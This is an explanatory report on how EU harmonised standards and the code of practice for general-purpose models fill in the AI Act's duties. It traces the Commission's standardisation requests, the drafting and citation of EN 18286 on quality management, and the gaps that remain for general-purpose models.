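# EU harmonised standards for the AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose AI models

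## How EU law uses standards and codes to fill in the AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. Most of its duties fall on providers, the companies and other bodies that develop an AI system or model and put it on the European market under their own name. The Act states these duties mainly as results to achieve. For instance, a provider must reduce a system's risks to an acceptable level or test a model with up-to-date methods, but the Act gives no figure for acceptable risk and no test procedure.

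Harmonised standards and codes of practice should supply that detail. Harmonised standards are technical texts that private European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Codes of practice are voluntary texts that companies, academics and others draw up with the Commission's help. The Commission has asked for standards for AI systems in sensitive uses and relies on a code for general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Google's Gemini.

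### The method of 1985

European legislators used to write technical specifications into law one product at a time, and had to amend the law whenever the technology changed. *The 'New Approach'*, an explainer by the standards body CEN, calls this the Old Approach, and the EU still uses it for cars, food and cosmetics. The alternative dates from the *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985*, in which national ministers backed a plan to stop the spread of "excessively technical separate Directives for each product".

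Under the resolution, legislation sets only "essential requirements", chiefly for safety, and standards organisations write the technical specifications. The specifications remain voluntary, but national authorities must presume that a product made to them meets the essential requirements. A producer who chooses another design has to prove that it meets those requirements. The ministers made it a condition that public authorities remain responsible for safety. The essential requirements also had to be precise enough for certification bodies to apply directly where no standard existed, so the law was meant to work without the standards, though less conveniently.

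Toy safety law is a simple example. Article 10 of the European Union's *Directive 2009/48/EC* (2009) forbids toys that endanger children in foreseeable use, "bearing in mind the behaviour of children", but that wording includes nothing an engineer can measure. The standard EN 71-1 provides measurable tests, such as one for finger entrapment in ride-on toys, in which a tester tries rods of set diameters in the gaps around the wheels. Following the standards is legally voluntary but easier for most firms, because a manufacturer who follows the relevant ones in full can normally assess the toy itself. One who applies them only in part, or not at all, must go to a "notified body", an independent assessor that examines and certifies the toy, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Drafting for compliance* (2025).

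The Commission can also withdraw the presumption. In January 2024 Germany objected that EN 71-1 did not cover the dangers of "wave rollers", low ride-on toys that a child steers and drives with the feet, leaving the hands free near the wheels, where fingers could be crushed or torn off. CEN's toy committee answered that the toy in the reported accident seemed not to comply with the existing standard, and that the committee was already revising the clause in question. Germany replied that the revision proved its point. In September 2025 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1785* (2025) upheld Germany's objection. It withdrew the presumption from two clauses of the standard for wave rollers and left the effect of the rest unchanged. Correcting this one gap took about twenty months, even though the product was familiar and the injury was known.

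### Who writes and who approves

Three organisations are responsible for European standards: CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation), CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical engineering) and ETSI (for telecommunications). *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) explains that they are independent of the EU institutions. National standards bodies send experts to their committees and vote on CEN and CENELEC drafts. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint technical committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

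The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request. Its officials attend JTC 21's meetings as counsellors and observers but do not draft the standards, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the Commission compares it with the Act. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it by publishing its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Citation creates the presumption of conformity, so an authority that doubts that a provider following the standard complies with the Act then carries the burden of proof. A standard that CEN and CENELEC have finished but the Commission has not cited may be excellent guidance, but it does not shift the burden of proof.

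The AI Office, which matters most for general-purpose models, is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. The definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online edition of the Act, describes it as a "function" of the Commission, and any reference to the AI Office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission.

### Two regimes in one Act

The Act regulates AI systems by what people use them for and general-purpose models by what the models can do.

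An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I and requires third-party assessment. An AI system that halts an infusion pump when it detects an overdose would likely qualify. A system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes biometrics and the administration of justice. A system on that list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, but the provider must document why.

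Articles 8 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires providers to have a quality management system, a set of procedures for keeping their work in order. None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026 that amended the Act, moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products. Its preamble gives late standards as one of the reasons.

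*Article 51* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the definition of a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different systems and applications. Article 53 requires providers of such models, among other things, to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, and summarise their training content.

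Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The European Commission describes this as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. The legal definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 52 Procedure*, is narrower than the phrase's everyday meaning. The risk must be specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

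Capability is hard to measure, so the Act uses the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. *Article 51*, as published on the European Commission's site, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary calculations of a computer. Ten thousand chips, each running continuously at 10^15 operations a second, would reach that total in about twelve days. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve. This presumption places extra duties on a provider, unlike the presumption of conformity, which helps a provider show that it has met its duties.

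Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Only the Commission supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most high-risk systems.

### Standards, common specifications and codes

Article 40 applies the method of 1985 to both regimes in the AI Act. The current text, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, gives a presumption of conformity to "high-risk AI systems or general-purpose AI models" that follow cited standards, as far as those standards cover the duty in question. It also instructs the Commission to request standards without undue delay for all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and, "as applicable", for the duties on general-purpose models. The phrase "as applicable" seems to give the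 Commission some discretion. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. As of October 2026 it had made no such request for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that is regularly updated by the Parliament's research service.

The presumption of conformity in Article 40(1) extends to Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems, which ends at Article 15, but the quality management duty in Article 17 is in Section 3. The Commission nevertheless requested a standard on quality management, which was the first of the requested standards to appear, in October 2026. In July 2026, the European Union added a paragraph to Article 40 that mentions a presumption of conformity with both sections, but it does so in an instruction to request further standards, and the EU did not change the wording of Article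 40(1).

Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment by a notified body if it follows harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI may use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, covering everything in Articles 8 to 15. If neither exists, it has to pay for the assessment.

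Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself as a fallback, and they give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. The European Commission's *Article 41* sets two conditions for adopting them. First, the Commission must have requested a standard, and the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline, departed from what was asked, or dealt too weakly with fundamental rights. Second, there must be no suitable standard already cited or likely to be cited within a reasonable period. A provider that departs from common specifications must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal the specifications once it cites a standard on the same subject.

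Article 41 formally covers general-purpose models too, but its first condition is that the Commission has asked the standards bodies to draft a standard. The Commission has never done so for these models. Until it does, it cannot use common specifications for them.

Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office "shall encourage and facilitate" codes of practice for general-purpose AI models that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Office may invite model providers and national authorities to help draft them, and civil society, industry and academia may support the work. The Commission could have imposed its own common rules if no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025. The code appeared in July 2025, and the Commission endorsed it.

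A code has less legal force than a standard. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published", according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Providers who follow neither a code nor a standard have to show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. Signing the code therefore gives a company a recognised way to make its case, but the burden of proof stays with the company. According to the preamble to the EU's amending regulation, codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. The same regulation removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. Read literally, Article 55(2) makes the code a temporary measure, but no standard has been requested,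 so nobody can say when one will replace it.

### What "state of the art" requires

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". To comply, a company has to decide which dangerous abilities to test for, whether testers may switch off the model's safeguards, how many hours they get, and what result should stop a release. The Act does not specify any of this, so two competent teams could disagree on every point and both claim to work at the state of the art.

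The high-risk rules have the same gap. Article 9 requires the risk that remains after all precautions to be "acceptable", and Pouget and colleagues ask to whom it must be acceptable. They point out that food safety experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million, which a laboratory can check. They doubt that standards writers will find similar numbers for AI, because the field is too varied and lacks decades of experience with stable products. They expect standards that prescribe a process and leave much to expert judgement.

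In their 1985 resolution, the ministers wanted requirements that a certifier could apply without a standard. By that measure the law itself has a weakness, because a certifier who had only Article 55 and a new model could not say with any confidence whether the provider had complied. The document that fills in the article's wording therefore determines much of what the duty is, as well as making compliance more convenient.

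It matters who writes the standards and codes that fill in the AI Act. A harmonised standard needs expert consensus, comments from the national bodies and a formal vote before the Commission begins its final assessment, and a working group may drop a contested passage so that a draft can proceed. A code needs no national vote and can be finished faster. But the Commission, through the AI Office, helps to produce the code, judges whether it is adequate and supervises the companies that sign it, whereas outside bodies write the standards. Critics also question the legitimacy of those bodies, complaining that meetings are closed and that technology companies have the money to dominate them. It is also unclear whether a standards body could specify how to evaluate the most capable models competently before advances in the models make the specification outdated.

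## What the Commission asked the standards bodies to write

The Commission asked for the high-risk standards before the AI Act was adopted. It proposed the Act in April 2021 and wanted the standards ready by the time the law applied, which it then expected around the end of 2024, according to the CEN-CENELEC newsletter item *ETUC's position on the draft standardization request*. It therefore circulated a first draft of its request in May 2022, while the European Parliament and the national governments were still negotiating the law. The standards bodies began working from the proposal, and the Commission later had to rewrite the request to fit the final Act.

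### One draft and two decisions

According to a news item, Table.Media's *AI* (2022), the May 2022 draft named all three European standards organisations. The next version, the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022), dated 5 December 2022, is addressed only to CEN and CENELEC. It required them only to consult ETSI, the telecommunications body, chiefly about security.

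The December draft listed ten areas, all with a deadline of 31 January 2025. It called for "European standards" rather than harmonised ones because no law yet existed for them to support. The Commission wrote that it might amend the request once the Act passed, and that any harmonised standards should build on the work already done. Until it amended the request, a company that followed the new standards would gain no presumption of conformity.

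On 22 May 2023 the Commission adopted the request as decision C(2023)3215, which standards bodies know as M/593. It kept the ten areas and still referred to the 2021 proposal. The deadline moved by three months, to the end of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC accepted the request.

By the autumn of 2024 M/593 was out of date. The Act had entered into force in August with a text that differed from the proposal, and in September CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. In January 2025 the Commission published its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025), which would have corrected M/593 line by line. The draft changed "European standards" to "harmonised standards" and references to the proposal to references to the Act, and it added an annex setting out what the standards had to contain. The Commission later decided that the changes were too extensive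 for an amendment, so it repealed M/593 and replaced it with C(2025)3871, or M/613, published as *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025).

The new deadline was 31 August 2025. It was seven and a half months away when the Commission drafted the amendment in January, but only ten weeks away when the Commission signed the decision on 23 June. CEN and CENELEC also had two months to submit an updated work plan, so the plan could fall due about a week before the standards. They missed the August deadline for the standards, and by October they were aiming for the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). M/613 expires on 28 February 2027.

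In M/613, the Commission also gave the wrong number for the earlier request, which was meant to stay in force if CEN and CENELEC had refused the new one. In the European Commission's *Notification system*, a public list of draft requests, that number belongs to a request about measuring volatile organic compounds in the air.

### The ten areas

The ten areas stayed the same from December 2022 to June 2025, but the Commission changed how it described them. In 2022 it spelled out what the standards should contain. For remote biometric identification, for instance, it wanted a measure requiring at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In M/613 it mostly dropped such descriptions and told CEN and CENELEC to "comprehensively cover all elements" of a particular article of the Act.

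| Area | Article of the Act | What the standards should help a provider do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Find, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life |
| Data governance and quality | 10 | Choose and check the data for training and testing, including for bias |
| Record keeping | 12 | Make the system log events automatically, so that people can trace what it did |
| Transparency | 13 | Give the organisations that use the system the information they need to interpret its output |
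| Human oversight | 14 | Enable people to monitor the system and intervene |
| Accuracy | 15(3) | Choose, measure and declare how well the system performs its task |
| Robustness | 15(4) | Keep the system working despite errors, faults and feedback loops |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) | Resist attacks such as tampering with the training data |
| Quality management | 17 | Run the procedures that keep the company's systems compliant, including after sale |
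| Conformity assessment | 43 | Check compliance, alone or with an outside assessor |

Article 11, on technical documentation, has no area of its own. The Commission told CEN and CENELEC to cover it in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management.

An area may need several standards. By late 2024 JTC 21 had listed 37 pieces of work in support of the Act, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a policy brief by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service. The JRC expected a few of these documents to contain most of the general requirements and to refer to the others for detail.

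The Commission needed to define accuracy because the everyday statistical meaning can mislead. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a system that calls everybody healthy is right 99% of the time and misses every case. Shrishak (2023), in *ICCL recommendations in European Commission’s AI standardisation request*, noted that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had warned of this in early 2022. In M/593 the Commission defined accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task "for which it has been designed", and treated statistical accuracy as one possible measure among several. Shrishak welcomed the definition but still thought the word misleading. M/613 keeps the definition and says the standards must require providers to measure and validate their accuracy figures reliably, whereas under the 2022 draft the standards only had to allow providers to declare them.

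In M/613, the Commission asked for test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, but not for one pass mark that would apply to every system. JRC researchers doubted that a general standard could prescribe accuracy thresholds for all high-risk systems, and they had similar doubts about logging, human oversight and robustness. They wanted strict rules for how a provider chooses and justifies its own measures. An assessor could then check whether the maker of a recruitment tool had set its error limit by the required method, but the standard would not give the limit itself. This approach is very different from the toy standard's metal rods, and close to what Pouget and colleagues had predicted in 2022.

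The standards also have to reflect the "state of the art", which the Commission has defined in nearly the same words since 2022. It means technical capability based on consolidated findings and accepted in the field as good practice. It does not necessarily include research "still in an experimental stage". The definition protects companies from having to follow methods that may not work. But AI techniques often move quickly from the laboratory into products, as the JRC paper pointed out, and in 2024 the existing international standards did not address many systems based on generative AI. A committee that waits for consolidated findings may therefore have little guidance to offer on the newest products.

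### Conditions on the work

M/593 required a progress report every six months. M/613 shortened the interval to three months, but the Commission still gave it as six in a later reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

In their reports, CEN and CENELEC must cover progress on the drafts and describe how they gave small companies and civil society a real part in the work and made sure that the standards respect fundamental rights and data protection law. The Commission also wanted public authorities to take part at every stage, so that they would not object to a finished standard as Germany did over the wave rollers.

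The wording became weaker in one respect. The 2022 draft told CEN and CENELEC to report any "undue interference" that threatened the Commission's policy objectives, the public interest or the rights of people with disabilities. Both that draft and M/593 said that the public interest "should take a prominent role" in the work. Shrishak asked how the Commission would check this when some participants had business models that might conflict with the public interest. M/613 contains neither sentence, although its annex asks for a high level of protection of public interests.

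The Commission also prefers international standards where they fit. The two main international bodies are ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. CEN and CENELEC have long-standing agreements with them and can adopt an ISO or IEC text as a European standard. This saves work and lets a company that sells worldwide follow one document instead of two. The 2022 draft allowed such adoptions if CEN and CENELEC adapted the texts to EU law. M/613 is stricter, in that a harmonised standard should be based on an international one only if the two are compatible in purpose and approach, including in their definitions.

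### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not qualify

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for an AI management system, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to control its work on AI. The quality management system that Article 17 requires sounds much the same. The Commission had already asked for a European standard on quality management, which raised the question of whether CEN and CENELEC could simply adopt the ISO/IEC text. Companies that already used it would have had little to change.

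The AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith's article on the European draft. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission said it had ruled the international standard unsuitable for Article 17 because it had found "foundational differences" in what the two texts mean by risk and in what their management systems are for.

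International AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, according to a JRC paper. They treat risk as anything that could keep a company from reaching its goals, such as a lawsuit or the loss of a large customer. In the Act, risk combines the probability and severity of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission's draft of December 2022 already described risk management in the Act's terms, a year before ISO/IEC 42001 came out.

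The two meanings can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a company sells software for ranking job applicants, and a fault in it wrongly rejects 200 qualified older people a year. Few of them will ever learn why, so the company expects complaints to cost it €20,000 a year, while fixing the fault would cost €300,000. If the company considers only its own objectives, it can record a small risk and accept it. Under the Act, it has to consider the harm to the 200 people in full, even though they have little chance of winning a lawsuit. Conversely, a leak of the company's sales plans could ruin it, but would not count as a risk under the Act if it harmed nobody's health, safety or rights.

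The two approaches would give similar results if a company made the fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, but the Act does not leave that choice to the company. Smith similarly says that a harmonised standard may not let a provider choose safeguards from a list at its own discretion, which ISO/IEC 42001 allows for its list of controls.

The disagreement about purpose is partly about what the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 mainly covers the organisation, whereas the Act regulates products, and a well-organised company can still sell a harmful product. In the European draft, "quality" therefore means compliance with the Act's obligations for providers. Smith says this surprises people who are used to other quality management systems.

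Companies that adopted ISO/IEC 42001 early can still use some of that work. The JRC authors thought that some of its clauses could be reused, and the European draft has an annex that maps its structure to the international standard. Still, the ruling caused a delay. CEN and CENELEC adopted their own standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). That was about two and a half years after ISO/IEC 42001 came out.

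In 2024 JTC 21 made a similar choice about two other key standards, those on risk management and trustworthiness. It declined to develop them jointly with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context", according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in the committee.

### What the requests leave out

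Neither M/593 nor M/613 requests a standard on general-purpose models or systemic risk. A 2024 JRC paper says that the request excluded the duties for such models, but that the standards should still work for high-risk systems that include a general-purpose model. If a recruitment tool runs on one of OpenAI's models, for example, the standards apply to the tool and its provider but do not cover how OpenAI tests the model for dangerous capabilities.

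In May 2023 the Commission had little to request for general-purpose models, because the 2021 proposal had no separate rules for them. By 2025 the Act had such rules, and the Commission planned to request standards for them. *The 2025 annual Union work programme for European standardisation* (European Commission, 2025), published that March, listed standards on the "obligations for providers of general-purpose artificial intelligence models" and on developing those models in an energy-efficient way. M/613 followed three months later and covered neither. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission wanted to try out the code of practice first.

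Adding an eleventh area to M/613 would probably not be enough to cover general-purpose models, because a request for standards on them would need a different starting point for assessing risk. The Commission asked for standards that deal with the risks of AI systems "in view of their intended purpose", and it defined accuracy by the task the system was designed to perform. A recruitment tool has an intended purpose, so its provider can work out who might be harmed and how. A general-purpose model can perform many tasks that its provider never chose, and some of the most serious concerns are about uses that no provider intends.

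## How a draft becomes a standard with legal effect

As of October 2026, EN 18286, on quality management, was the only requested standard to have completed the whole procedure, from the Commission's request to citation in the Official Journal. That took almost three and a half years from the first request in May 2023. The other standards have to go through the same steps.

### From the request to a first draft

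CEN and CENELEC can refuse a standardisation request, and EU law gives them a month to answer. If they accept, the technical committee has to turn the subjects listed in the request into separate projects. Each project starts as a "new work item", with a title and a scope, and goes to a ballot. From early 2027, experts may begin drafting during that ballot, according to CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process*.

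A working group then writes the text. For EN 18286 this was JTC 21's Working Group 2, which also handles the standards on risk management and conformity assessment. The experts negotiate until nobody maintains a serious objection, which is roughly what standards bodies mean by consensus, rather than voting clause by clause. The length of this step is the hardest to predict. The draft of EN 18286 reached public enquiry in October 2025, 29 months after the first request.

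Much of the negotiation is about verbs, because changing "shall" to "should" turns a requirement into a recommendation. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that in a European standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility.

The Commission has no vote at this stage, but its officials can warn the experts that a passage will cause problems later. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said seven officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation.

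### Enquiry and formal vote

When the working group finishes, the central office of CEN and CENELEC edits the draft and prepares it for public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Webinar for Standards Drafters* (2026) warns that a draft that uses the wrong template can be rejected. The national standards bodies get four weeks to prepare their consultations. Translation into French and German takes eight weeks and overlaps with the start of the enquiry, which can open with the English text alone.

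The national bodies each run the enquiry in their own country, and anyone with an interest can comment, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by JTC 21 to government officials. Each body then sends in its vote and comments. The enquiry on prEN 18286 ("prEN" marks a draft) ran for twelve weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to the software vendor Lumenova AI (2025).

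To pass, a draft needs a majority of the members that vote and a larger majority when votes are weighted by country size. Abstentions do not count. If the draft fails, the committee has to rework it and will usually need a second enquiry.

After a positive vote, the committee still has to deal with the comments, and it records its decision on each one in a table. If it wants to change the technical content, the members must approve or reject the revised text as it stands in a formal vote. Otherwise, it can skip the formal vote, and the central office publishes the enquiry draft with only editorial corrections. CEN does not allow the committee to skip the vote if a consultant who checks drafts for the Commission has assessed the draft negatively, unless the committee resolves the problem while dealing with the comments.

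CEN and CENELEC agreed in October 2025 that the delayed AI standards could go straight to publication after a positive enquiry. A revised text of EN 18286 nevertheless went to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a page from an online standards shop. A formal vote lasts four weeks, so the committee and the editors had spent about sixteen weeks after the enquiry dealing with the comments and preparing the final text. Nobody may change the technical content after the vote.

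Sources give different dates for what happened next because they refer to different steps. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that the members approved the standard in June. CEN and CENELEC formally adopted it on 12 July and announced its publication on 30 July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The European Parliament's briefing puts publication in October 2026, which is when the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal.

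After publication, each national body has to adopt the text unchanged as a national standard. The Slovenian body, for example, issued the enquiry draft with the same content under its own number, oSIST prEN 18286.

### What EN 18286 asks of a provider

The October 2025 draft, whose opening clauses iTeh Standards reproduces, starts with planning. A provider must identify which legal requirements apply to its AI systems and keep reviewing them. It decides which systems its quality management system covers and then writes a compliance strategy. The strategy must address the quality management system itself, the Act's requirements for the AI system, data management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents.

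The provider chooses how to show that its system meets each of the Act's requirements, such as accuracy or human oversight. It can follow a cited harmonised standard, common specifications, another standard or its own technical solution. One example in the draft is a maker of AI fall detectors that relies on a method it developed, based on a detailed risk assessment.

A company could follow EN 18286 closely and still sell an inaccurate system, because the standard requires it to plan for accuracy and keep records of that plan, but the measures and limits have to come from elsewhere.

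Other clauses cover management and staff, including who is responsible for what and whether they are competent to do it. Further clauses cover design, testing and documentation, and one covers environmental sustainability. After sale, the provider has to manage its suppliers and any changes to the system, monitor how the system performs, report serious incidents and correct failures. Small companies can scale the procedures to their size. A company, such as a medical device maker, that already has a quality management system can add the new requirements to it.

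Under the draft, the provider of the recruitment software that wrongly rejects 200 qualified older people a year would need a procedure for discovering the problem after the sale, people responsible for acting on it, and a way to decide whether it counts as a serious incident. The draft uses the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination could qualify even if nobody was physically hurt.

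The draft does not ask for a numerical score for the severity of harm to such rights. It asks the provider to consider how many people are at risk, whether the harm can be undone, and whether children or others who face a disproportionate risk are among them. It also suggests ways to check that the company's safeguards work:

- consulting people whom the system may affect, or organisations that represent them
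- testing the system in real-world conditions
- having independent experts from several fields review it
- consulting the public bodies that enforce fundamental rights

These suggestions are in a note and use the verb "can", so a provider that consulted nobody would not break a requirement, though it would still have to verify its safeguards.

### The annex that links clauses to the law

Every cited standard for the AI Act will have an annex that maps the Act's requirements to clauses of the standard, according to the European Commission's FAQ. In EN 18286 this is Annex ZA. A standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the duties it covers, and a provider or an authority can check the annex to see which duties those are.

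The draft's headings suggest how such a mapping works. Article 17 requires a strategy for regulatory compliance, which clause 4.4 of the draft addresses. It also requires procedures for data management (clause 8.5), monitoring after sale (clause 9.4) and reporting serious incidents (clause 9.5). If the annex left out incident reporting, a provider that followed clause 9.5 fully could still have to prove to an authority that its reporting procedure complied with the Act.

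Bisconti and Galisai argue that the mapping should be traceable clause by clause, so that companies, assessors and authorities work to the same requirements. They expect a vague annex to weaken the presumption of conformity and make litigation more likely.

The presumption in Article 40(1) of the Act does not cover Article 17, a problem that more precise wording in Annex ZA would not solve. In the October 2025 draft, the annex's title refers to the Act's "essential requirements", and the draft does not count quality management among them. The preamble to M/613 likewise describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. The Commission has nevertheless acted as though the presumption covers Article 17 by requesting and citing EN 18286. Legislators may well have intended that, but a court may have to settle the point if an authority challenges a company's quality management system.

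### The Commission's assessment

The Commission must assess a standard before citing it. Under many other EU laws, it relies on outside experts, called harmonised standards (HAS) consultants, to check drafts as they are developed. For the AI Act, it chose to use its own staff in the AI Office, with support from the JRC. These officials still use the consultants' checklist, which the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Several of the checklist's criteria are difficult for AI standards to meet.

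One criterion is that the wording must be clear enough to leave "no room for arbitrary choices". The JRC favoured strict rules for how a provider chooses its accuracy threshold, and such rules could meet this criterion. If a standard only requires the threshold to be appropriate, two assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

A standard must also be consistent with EU law, without interpreting legal requirements or repeating them unsuitably. Drafters therefore have to add detail to the law without changing what it means. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, for example, copied most of its legal definitions from the Act with small changes of wording, but it altered the definition of a "substantial modification", a change to a system after sale that the provider had not planned for in its original assessment. In the Act, such a change counts if it affects compliance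 with Section 2 or alters the system's intended purpose. The draft replaced the reference to Section 2 with "applicable regulatory requirements", which it defined to include at least the whole Act. Read literally, the draft's definition covers more changes than the Act's.

The checklist also calls for appropriate, reproducible tests that show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. This is straightforward for a toy because two laboratories that push the same rod into the same gap will get the same result. Bisconti and Galisai point out that an AI model can give different outputs for the same input, even with nominally identical settings. Engineers can often prevent this by fixing the random numbers, hardware and software versions, but then the test may not reflect how the system behaves in real use.

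One proposal is to define reproducibility as stability in what a test measures, not as identical outputs. Suppose two laboratories run the same recruitment tool on the same 1,000 qualified applicants. One finds that the tool wrongly rejects 62 of them (6.2%), the other finds 65 (6.5%), and the two lists of names differ slightly. These results would fail a requirement for identical outputs, but they would meet a standard that allowed the error rate to vary by half a percentage point between runs. Someone would still have to decide how much variation is safe for each use.

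The last of these criteria is that requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the company's competence or resources. This makes sense for a standard on toys or cybersecurity, but a quality management standard is about the company. The October 2025 draft had clauses called "Resources" and "Competence". Article 17 itself imposes a duty on the provider's organisation, so the Commission could hardly have applied this criterion literally. Its decision to cite EN 18286 suggests that officials use the checklist with some judgement.

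### The review of February 2025

In February 2025, while all the drafts were still in progress, the Commission reviewed every one of them against the same checklist. About a dozen officials took part, from the JRC and several units of the department that includes the AI Office. The European Commission reported three main kinds of problem:

- the level of detail in the technical requirements
- the way the standards worked together
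- the structure and scope of the standards

It did not say whether the drafts had too much detail or too little, and either could cause trouble. A very general requirement gives an assessor nothing to check, while a very specific one may suit a medical scanner but make no sense for recruitment software. The other problems are typical of standards that different groups write at the same time, where two drafts may cover the same duty and no draft covers another.

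The Commission looked early because, under the older arrangement with consultants, standards often reached the end of the process with faults that led to rejection or further revision. Nobody may change the technical content after the formal vote, so a fault found then can mean repeating much of the procedure. The early review also gave the officials practice for the final assessments.

The Commission cannot rewrite a standard. It regards the technical content as the responsibility of the standards bodies and checks whether the result matches the law and the request. If a finished standard falls short, the Commission can decline to cite it, and has said it would then reconsider whether to write common specifications.

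The Commission cited EN 18286, the quality management standard, on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It announced the citation five days later, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports. The citation came about three months after the standard's adoption. In the Commission's view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited. The quality management duty in Article 17 does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so companies have more than a year to implement the standard before authorities can enforce the duty.

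If a national government or the European Parliament objects that a cited standard does not fully meet the law, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation, as it did for the toy standard and the wave rollers.

### The other standards in the set

JTC 21 describes five of its projects as foundational: the trustworthiness framework, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. More specific standards, on subjects such as datasets and bias, supplement them. The table matches the main standards to the areas of the Commission's request based on their titles. It uses the July 2026 list in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards body.

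| Area of the request | Main JTC 21 standards | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Data governance and quality | prEN 18284 on datasets; prEN 18283 on bias | In development |
| Record keeping | prEN 18229-1 on logging | In development |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281 on evaluating computer vision systems | In development |
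| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

Robustness is missing from the table because no standard on the list has it in its title. The list includes only major projects, so it may be incomplete. The only accuracy standard on the list is for computer vision, so it would be of no use to the maker of a recruitment tool that reads written applications. ISO and IEC are working on a standard for evaluating systems that process language, but an international standard gives no presumption of conformity unless CEN and CENELEC adopt it and the Commission cites it.

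JTC 21 had published 18 documents by July 2026, but most of those named in the data sheet are technical reports, which contain background and guidance. Another is a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. The number of publications is therefore a poor measure of progress on the Commission's request.

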